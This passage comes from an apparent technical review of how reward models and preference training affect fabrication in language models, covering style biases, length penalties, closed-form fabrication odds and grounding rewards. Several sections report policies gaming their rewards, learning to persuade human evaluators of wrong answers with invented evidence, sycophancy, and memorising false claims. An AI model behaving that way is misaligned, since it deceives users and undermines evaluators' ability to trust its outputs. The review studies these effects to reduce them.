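Some of the cues are very simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold text. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assembled pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style favored the response the user rejected. Five reward models agreed with the users in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench-Hard,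 another test for such biases. The Arena pairs were chosen to be difficult, so these figures show how the models perform when style and substance conflict, not in ordinary use. However, training rewards a policy for finding such cases.

Both teams tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model of this kind turns an answer into a vector h and takes a weighted sum of its entries as the score. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of padded and concise answers, took the direction p (of length 1) from one average to the other, and removed that component before scoring:

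corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases about length and hedging, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the corrections combined. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with right ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues instead edited the weights of the sum and chose the corrections separately for each dataset. Their stronger version raised average agreement on the Arena pairs by 18 points, to about 51%, which is still no better than guessing.

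### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The obvious remedy for long answers is to charge for length, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can move the problem somewhere else. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a current reward model, using this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

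With λ at 4, an answer of 300 tokens loses 12 points and one of 200 loses 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer answers right on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that tested only those would have missed the drop. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the correlation between surface features. When longer answers no longer raised the score, training raised it through confidence instead. Hedges also add length, so the penalty may have encouraged the policy to cut them.

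With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model. This is evidence that preference training doesn't always make a model less truthful. The result comes from one small policy and one reward model, though the team repeated each run four times.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than just moved it. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show this, because the policy will later write answers unlike those in the set. They recommend testing what the policy writes after optimization, with at least two starting models, and reporting length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness together.

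### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the reward model that best predicts careful judgments isn't always the best choice. They used a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, written from several passages of text, and trained separate reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness. They saved each reward model at different points in its training to get versions with different accuracies.

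| Reward model | Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% |

They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, on each version. Separate reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78% scored the results. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

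Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models were overfitted and that moderately accurate ones gave feedback better suited to the task, but their measurements don't show a single cause. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best one for relevance gave higher and more variable rewards, the best one for factuality gave higher but less variable rewards, and the best one for completeness gave lower but more variable rewards. Some of the moderately accurate models' apparent advantage could also be measurement error, because the factuality evaluator was wrong on more than a fifth of its own test cases and was barely more accurate than the best reward model it helped to judge.

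There is still good reason to expect some mismatch, because accuracy depends on which response in a pair scores higher, while training depends on the size of the scores. If every score in the earlier DPO example doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but the shift in relative probability would grow from a factor of 7.4 to one of 55. Lamparth and colleagues show more generally that two reward models can agree on the order of every pair and still produce different policies. Accuracy is useful, but the trained policy's outputs should be checked too.

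### Does preference training teach models to mislead?

All of these studies concern what a reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made a stronger claim, which they published at ICLR 2025. They argued that ordinary preference training, with no intention to deceive, makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

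The main task used stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and another on people's judgments of such arguments. In a programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The team paid 35 people, who could consult the passage, to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes.

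| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The models invented evidence before and after training, but people found it more convincing after training. In one case, the trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, the policy became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

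In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reported serious problems in the original paper's code. They reproduced its training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped, but each of their policies chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to determine the answer, so the policy usually couldn't find it. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage, so they couldn't recognize the right answer.

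The three then corrected the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the passages and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose.

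That last run doesn't fit the article's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If that were the only cause, the hacking should have come back, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have helped prevent it. The run shows that the full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy, since little else differed between the two runs.

The original team replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. The ICLR Blogposts article argues in response that the paper doesn't mention these limits and presents its setup as standard practice. The critics have the better case on this point, because a claim about what normally happens has to be tested in a normal setup, and developers would not knowingly train a model on questions it has no way to answer.

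But the re-examination didn't repeat the human study, correct the task-specific reward or retrain the programming models, although it found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. It casts doubt on why the 35 evaluators were misled and whether the same would happen in a properly built system, but nobody has shown that they weren't misled. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll still consider the risk plausible, especially when a company optimizes for its users' reactions instead of paid annotators' judgments.

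This leaves a narrower claim, that training can make wrong answers more persuasive without making them less frequent when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the evidence. Much historical writing meets that condition. A reward model that scores a paragraph about an obscure medieval siege without sources is in the same position as the one that never saw the passage. In the corrected experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary preferences was enough to teach the policy correct answers once both could read the passage.

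## Why a reward that ignores truth can increase fabrication

The siege example in the last section compared a false answer with a correct one. The same arithmetic applies to every answer a model might give to a prompt, and it gives an exact condition for when a reward makes fabrication more common.

### How the reward changes the rate

The calculation starts from the same result as DPO, the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalized objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it by treating the reward as evidence that updates the reference model:

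optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Now sort the possible answers to one prompt into those that contain a fabrication and those that don't. Let p be the share of fabricated answers under the reference model. Let F be the average of exp(reward/β) over the fabricated answers and G its average over the others, in both cases weighting each answer by its reference probability. After training, the fabricated answers have a total probability of pF/Z and the others have (1 − p)G/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

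new odds of fabrication = old odds × F / G

The odds of fabrication are p/(1 − p). As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference model fabricates in 30% of its answers, every fabricated answer gets a reward of 0.8, every other answer gets 0.6, and β is 0.1. The old odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. F/G is e^8/e^6, or about 7.39. Multiplying the two gives new odds of about 3.17, so the policy now fabricates in about 76% of its answers.

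The result depends heavily on β, because a weaker penalty makes the same gap in reward count for more:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Fabricated answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here:

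change in the rate = p × (1 − p) × (F − G) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost never fabricates or almost always does. With a starting rate of 1% instead of 30%, the rewards above would raise fabrication to only 7%.

Selecting answers by reward, without any training, has a similar effect. If a developer samples four answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, that answer will be fabricated whenever at least one of the four is. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁴, which is again 76%.

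Real training only approximates the formula, which predicts the direction of the change better than its size. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, PPO and GRPO optimize substitutes for this objective, and a short run may stop well before the optimum. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit it learns on one kind of question can spread to another.

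### When fabrication rises and when it doesn't

Fabrication becomes more common exactly when F is greater than G. A reward that favors neither group leaves the rate unchanged, even if it ignores truth. For instance, a readability reward won't add inventions if invented and accurate paragraphs are equally readable. A surface reward can even reduce fabrication if it happens to favor accurate answers, as BLEU did with the world population in 2000. Surface scoring raises fabrication only where invented detail scores better than the competing answers, which may be accurate, vaguer or abstentions.

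The fabrication rate can change even when fabricated and other answers have equal average rewards, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose that a judge catches half of the fabricated answers and gives them 0.2, while the other half still get 0.8. Fabricated answers now average 0.5, which is below the 0.6 for everything else. With β at 1, fabrication falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 61%, because the policy shifts towards the fabricated answers that the judge misses. To prevent a rise, the judge would have to catch about 87% of fabricated answers when β is 0.1, compared with 40% when β is 1. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample for sycophancy, in which a few very highly rewarded answers reverse the direction of the change as training pressure grows.

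They also derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase, which for sycophancy is a penalty on agreement. In the first example, the equivalent correction for fabrication is to subtract 0.2 from the reward of every fabricated answer, which makes F equal to G. But this requires knowing which answers are fabricated, and a surface reward doesn't contain that information.

### Obscure subjects

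For a famous event, an accurate answer can be as detailed as an invented one. If a model can correctly name the bakery, street and month of the Great Fire of London, a reward for detail does little to favor invented details. The fabrication rate also starts low, which keeps p(1 − p) small.

A little-known siege differs in both respects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that models hallucinate more about knowledge that appears less often in their pretraining data, so the reference model produces plenty of fabrications for the reward to select. The honest alternatives also score lower. A model that has learned only that the town fell can write one vague sentence or state that the number of dead is unknown, and a reward for length or detail scores either answer low. Hedging also lowers the score from a typical reward model, as Fein and colleagues found with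 all five of theirs. The judge probably lacks information about the siege too, so it has no basis for penalizing the invented casualties.

An increase in fabrication is therefore likely but not certain. A judge that rewards brevity or penalizes unfamiliar detail could reduce fabrication instead.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what happens when the policy or the reward model lacks the relevant knowledge. They hypothesised that a fine-tuned model, when asked a question beyond what it learned in pretraining, gives a "blind guess", the response that would have worked best on average across the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the target answers to unfamiliar questions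 split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split.

A reward can set the blind guess too. Kang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the same kind of questions and on TriviaQA, paying +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One version of the reward also charged 3 points for abstaining, while the other charged nothing. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average:

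2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

If abstaining loses 3 points, answering is better whenever q, the probability of a correct answer, is above zero, but if abstaining has no penalty, answering is better only when q is above 0.6. As the questions became less familiar, the policy penalized for abstaining guessed more, while the other abstained more.

A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so it too makes a blind guess on unfamiliar inputs. It predicted high rewards for unfamiliar test answers, right or wrong, when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, and low rewards when they were all incorrect.

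The main experiment applied this to biographies and to plots of books and films. The intended reward was +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each false one, as measured by FActScore. Because FActScore was too slow to run on every answer during PPO, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict its results. They trained the standard reward model on scored answers from GPT-3.5. Some of those answers contained correct facts that were unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar details high scores. They trained the conservative reward model on scored answers from Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong and scored low, so this reward model learned to underrate unfamiliar details.

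On unfamiliar subjects the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward, and the conservative one did not. The policies differed as well:

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO policies wrote about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the supervised model described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote one general sentence about films with puppets.

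Training with the standard reward model still improved on supervised fine-tuning, so the model's overestimates weakened the training but did not reverse it. The formula allows for a worse result, and the effect was probably milder because the model's training labels came from checking facts. The model could recognize many familiar errors, and its scores became unreliable only where its knowledge ended. A reward model trained on preferences doesn't have such labels. The conservative model may also have done better because it was trained on text from the same base model that the policy started from, so the answers it scored were more like those it had seen in training. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of its conservatism.

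### Rewarding only the final answer

A related problem arises in training reasoning models, which commonly uses a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. This reward checks the truth of only the final answer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a false sentence in the reasoning along with the correct answer that follows.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argued that this kind of training substantially increases hallucination. They compared models with and without long-form reasoning on three benchmarks. For TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, another model judged whether each answer was truthful. For HaluEval, the tested model had to pick the correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers or correct choices.

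| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The largest drops are weak evidence about rewards because they come from the "Distill" models, which DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text from R1, with no reinforcement learning at this stage. Their HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Random choice between two answers would be right about half the time, so a score of 11.6% suggests that the model systematically preferred the wrong candidate or gave answers the scoring program couldn't read, not just that it lacked knowledge. The fall from DeepSeek-V3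 to R1 is more relevant, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the question as disputed for models that have completed post-training.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors began with an incorrect reasoning step. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the answer contradicted it. Because they chose only cases in which R1 did worse, the sample shows how R1's extra errors arose but not how often they occurred.

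They also argue mathematically that a 0-or-1 reward gives a noisy training signal on hard questions. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the simplest gradient estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), while its mean is proportional to p. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore proportional to √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 1%. On a hard question, training gets no signal most of the time and then a sudden jump. To find the rare correct answers, the policy has to keep sampling widely, which exposes it to more false ones. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer receives zero reward every time, so the reward never moves it away from that answer. In GRPO, all the answers in the group then get the same score, so every advantage is zero.

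The points about noise and about a model getting stuck on a wrong answer explain why training can fail to remove errors, but not why errors would become more common. Only the point about wide sampling addresses the increase, and Li and Ng show that some exploration is necessary without showing how much fabrication it produces.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) supply more direct evidence in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. For each training question with both correct and incorrect attempts, they had GPT-4.1-mini extract a false claim from the reasoning in a correct attempt. In one illustration, a chain of thought places Mount Everest in Arizona, then retracts this before giving the right answer.

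They turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question with three other wrong options, and measured how much more often the model picked its own claim after the update that rewarded it. The average rise was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims from questions outside the training set, which no reward had reinforced. The log-probability of the rewarded claims also jumped at the update and stayed higher. Whether the model had retracted a claim made almost no difference (0.08 points on average).

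The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets 0.38. A rare correct answer to a difficult question therefore reinforces everything in its reasoning about seven times as strongly as a correct answer to an easy one, and reasoning about difficult questions is the most likely to contain inventions. Between a quarter and just over half of all reasoning sentences contained a false claim, depending on the model and the question set. After training, the models were also 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about claims they had invented.

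This doesn't follow from the closed-form result alone, because if right and wrong answers contained equally many fabricated claims, the optimal policy would leave the overall rate of fabrication unchanged. But training uses only a few samples per prompt, and a fabricated claim that happens to appear in a successful sample gets reinforced by luck. The experiment shows that the models learned specific false claims, but not that their visible answers contain more of them. Accuracy on held-out questions rose with training. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing an option on a multiple-choice test is not the same as writing the claim unprompted. Most of their runs also had no KL penalty.

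An overall score can also rise while factual support falls. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports on a medical model that searches for evidence before it answers. When the model was rewarded only for its final answer, correctness rose by 0.60, relevance by 0.30 and consistency by 0.78, but factual support fell by 0.43 and overclaiming worsened slightly. The average of the five scores rose from 3.42 to 3.65. Faithfulness fell steadily throughout training while accuracy rose, because the model increasingly retrieved evidence but then answered from memory.

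Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A verifier compares each sentence with supplied evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores plus the 0 or 1 for the final answer. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence. If an answer has an advantage of +1.34, a contradicted sentence in it gets −1.34. If the answer's advantage is negative, a supported sentence gets the absolute value of that advantage.

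Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with FSPO on 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages raised its score from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its math results improved too. Some of that gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, so the comparison with GRPO is more informative. On HaluEval, FSPO beat both ordinary GRPO and a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but left the advantages unchanged. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 did not help further.

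The score of 0 is a weakness for historical writing. Li and Ng chose it to avoid punishing phrases such as "Wait", but a sentence about an invented treaty absent from the evidence also gets 0. That sentence lowers the average a little compared with a supported one, but its tokens keep the full +1.34 if the whole answer does well.

### Preference training that reduced fabrication

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the effect of human-feedback training on hallucination "remains debated". They cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who reported that such training made models more truthful on several tests, and, on the other side of the debate, Casper and colleagues (2023), who warned that reward models are imperfect stand-ins for truth and that optimizing against them can favor answers that merely sound plausible. They also cite Kalai and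 colleagues (2025), who argue that common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kang and colleagues' penalty for abstaining did the same on a small scale.

Their own experiments show that rewards are only one source of false statements. They asked models to choose between two similar scientists, such as Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, from a description containing one decisive fact, for example that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about that fact for both people. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations from pretraining, which a reward may strengthen or weaken but didn't create.

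Li and colleagues' 2024 study shows that preference training can reduce hallucination when the preferred answer is the one with fewer false statements. They collected answers from two seven-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna, and had GPT-4 list the false statements in each. GPT-4 then rewrote the answer, up to five times, until it found no more. Each original answer and its corrected version formed a preference pair, and the researchers used reward models trained on these pairs for PPO. Each reward model started from the same weights as its policy so that the two would have roughly the same knowledge, an idea close to Kang and colleagues' conservative reward models.

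| Answers with at least one false statement | Alpaca, before → after | Vicuna, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 72.6% → 70.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 49.5% → 48.5% |
| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 70.8% → 68.3% |
| Open domain | 65.3% → 55.3% | 64.5% → 53.8% |

The rate fell in every field, but barely in science, where the share of false statements within Alpaca's answers rose slightly, from 13.2% to 13.8%. The answers also became more concise, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. GPT-4 produced both the training labels and the test verdicts. Its verdicts matched human labels more than 91% of the time in every field, but Li and colleagues counted only statements it marked false, not those it marked unknown. GPT-4 could easily mark a fabrication about an obscure subject as unknown, and the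 test would then miss it.

The formula explains much of the disagreement. If the fabricated answers in the first example had scored 0.2 lower than the others instead of 0.2 higher, the same training would have cut fabrication from 30% to about 5%. Both cases are called "preference training", and both occurred in Lin and colleagues' FLAME study, depending on whether the preferences reflected helpfulness or factual precision.

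## Rewards that check claims against evidence

Stopping a reward from favoring fabrication requires knowing which answers contain fabricated claims. A grounding reward uses a verifier to estimate this. The verifier's mistakes do more damage in training than in ordinary fact-checking, because the policy learns to repeat whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary Victorian surveyor: "Thomas Hale, born in Bristol in 1812, surveyed the River Severn and won a medal at the Great Exhibition." According to the best source on him, he was born in Bristol in 1821 and surveyed the Severn. The source doesn't mention a medal, and he never won one.

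The verifier first splits the sentence into four claims: Hale was born in Bristol, Hale was born in 1812, Hale surveyed the Severn, and Hale won a medal at the Great Exhibition. Each claim has to include his name because the next step searches for evidence on each one separately.

The search may cover Wikipedia, the web or a set of documents collected in advance. A common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares embedding vectors instead.

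A judge then compares each claim with the passages. The judge is usually a language model given instructions, or a smaller natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. If the search finds the right page, the passages support the claims about Bristol and the Severn, contradict the one about 1812, and neither support nor contradict the one about the medal.

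Finally, a formula turns the verdicts into a number. The main choice is how to score the claim about the medal. Factual precision counts it as unsupported, while some rewards penalize only contradictions. The table shows scores for the original sentence and three variations.

| Version | Share of claims supported | Share not contradicted | 1 if nothing is contradicted, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
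| Original sentence | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Original plus six true claims about Bristol | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Year corrected, medal kept | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Year corrected, medal removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If these four answers made up a GRPO group, scoring by the share of supported claims would give advantages of −1.47, +0.21, −0.07 and +1.33. Training would reinforce the padded answer with two errors and slightly discourage the unpadded answer with one error. The all-or-nothing score would give −1, −1, +1 and +1. Padding would no longer help, but training would reinforce the answer with the invented medal as much as the clean one.

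Other formulas are designed to keep partial credit without rewarding padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes a reward that merges similar claims and weights each by how closely it relates to the sentences of the answer. An error in a central claim then lowers the reward more than one in an aside, and repeating true claims doesn't reduce the penalty.

### Early grounding rewards

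Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, replacing the single preference score with three reward models for different kinds of error. One scored short segments for irrelevance and repetition, one scored each sentence for factual errors, and one scored the whole answer for missing information. The method could therefore penalize a false sentence without penalizing the sentences around it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues later used the same division in work on reward model accuracy.

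In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced human labels with automatic factuality scores. They sampled several answers to each prompt and used the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one for DPO. One version of the score used FActScore to check claims against Wikipedia. The other used the model's confidence in each claim, without consulting any documents. Current rewards still use both approaches.

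### The binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues for a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, judges the whole answer at once against eight passages, which made training two to four times as fast as it was with claim-by-claim checking.

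The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Chen, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select those that required factual content. To avoid searching the web during training, they searched once per prompt beforehand, using a reference answer as the query, and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.

The main alternative was VeriScore, on which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had built their factuality reward. It extracts claims, checks them one at a time and rewards the share that passes. Chen, Asai and colleagues object that continuous scores of this kind, unlike binary ones, give partial credit, so a policy can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements or by replacing details with generalities that are hard to get wrong. Small changes in style can also move the score when they alter which claims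 the extractor finds.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, with several rewards. The table's first column averages results on biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects, and the second averages results on two sets of short questions that the model could decline to answer. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
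|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Using the general quality judge as the reward made unsupported claims more common in long answers, as the formula for fabrication odds predicts when invented detail scores well. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the factual error in one sample answer, the judge raised that answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

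On long answers, the two grounding rewards differed by only about three points for this model, but by nine points for the four-billion-parameter version. The binary reward had clearer advantages on short questions and in general helpfulness. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit damage to other abilities, while training typically ran for 2,000.

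Three further experiments tested which part of the design mattered. Converting VeriScore to a binary score with a cut-off of 0.5 left it sensitive to style. Rewarding the share of claims not contradicted led to correct but less relevant statements. Asking the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit styles that the verifier rated higher. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the reward works because it is both binary and based on the whole answer.

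#### What the binary reward encourages

The reward is 1 for both a correct answer and "I don't know", so on its own it never favors answering. The KL penalty has to preserve the correct answers the model would already give, and in practice it mostly did. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had kept the underlying knowledge.

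The reward also favors brevity. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims the model stopped making were unsupported. With a weaker KL penalty, one policy produced short, uninformative answers (see "Combining grounding with detail, relevance and writing quality").

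Like other 0-or-1 rewards, this one gives no training signal when every answer in a GRPO group fails. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a verifier rather than a writer, criticizes binary rewards for this and instead gives partial credit for sound reasoning. The binary retrieval-augmented reward avoids the problem partly because a short or cautious answer can pass.

Its most serious weakness for historical writing is that the verifier's instructions require a score of 1 for information that the documents neither support nor contradict, so Hale's medal would pass. The documents are least likely to contradict fabrications about obscure people, and dropping prompts with few documents removed many such people from training. The policy still improved on the test, which was stricter than the reward because it counted unsupported claims as false. It had apparently learned to be cautious about more than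 the contradictions it was trained to avoid. The results don't show how far this caution extends to subjects with almost no documentation.

### A second team retrains the rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward as baselines for a method of their own. They scored long answers with a version of VeriScore that also measures how much correct information an answer contains. It combines factual precision with helpfulness, which compares the number of supported claims, S, with the number expected for the subject, K:

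helpfulness = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × helpfulness / (precision + helpfulness)

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, with GPT-5 running the checks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
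| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards did well on Llama but had almost no effect on the two Qwen models from the original study. The new metric penalizes short answers, but that doesn't explain the lack of effect on Qwen. If the expected number of correct claims were 10, the drop from 30.0 claims to 13.6 that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for biographies would raise the new metric's score from about 44 to 73. If it were 30, the score would still rise by about 10 points. Luo and colleagues found that the score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 for the same model on biographies, so their retrained policy can't have improved in the same way.

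Differences in prompts, training length or the strength of the KL penalty could explain the gap. Teams also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume the published gains will appear in a new setup.

Luo and colleagues use a verifier to prepare training data rather than to compute a reward. They check the claims in each step of the model's reasoning and label the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the more cautious answer. VeriScore supplied both the labels and the test scores, which may partly explain the method's advantage over the two rewards.

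### CorVer: counting instead of judging

A judge that reads every sentence is slow, and it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy if both learned from similar text. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid using a judge in *Beyond Math and Code*. Their method, CorVer (short for Corpus Verify), counts how often two names appear near each other in Wikipedia.

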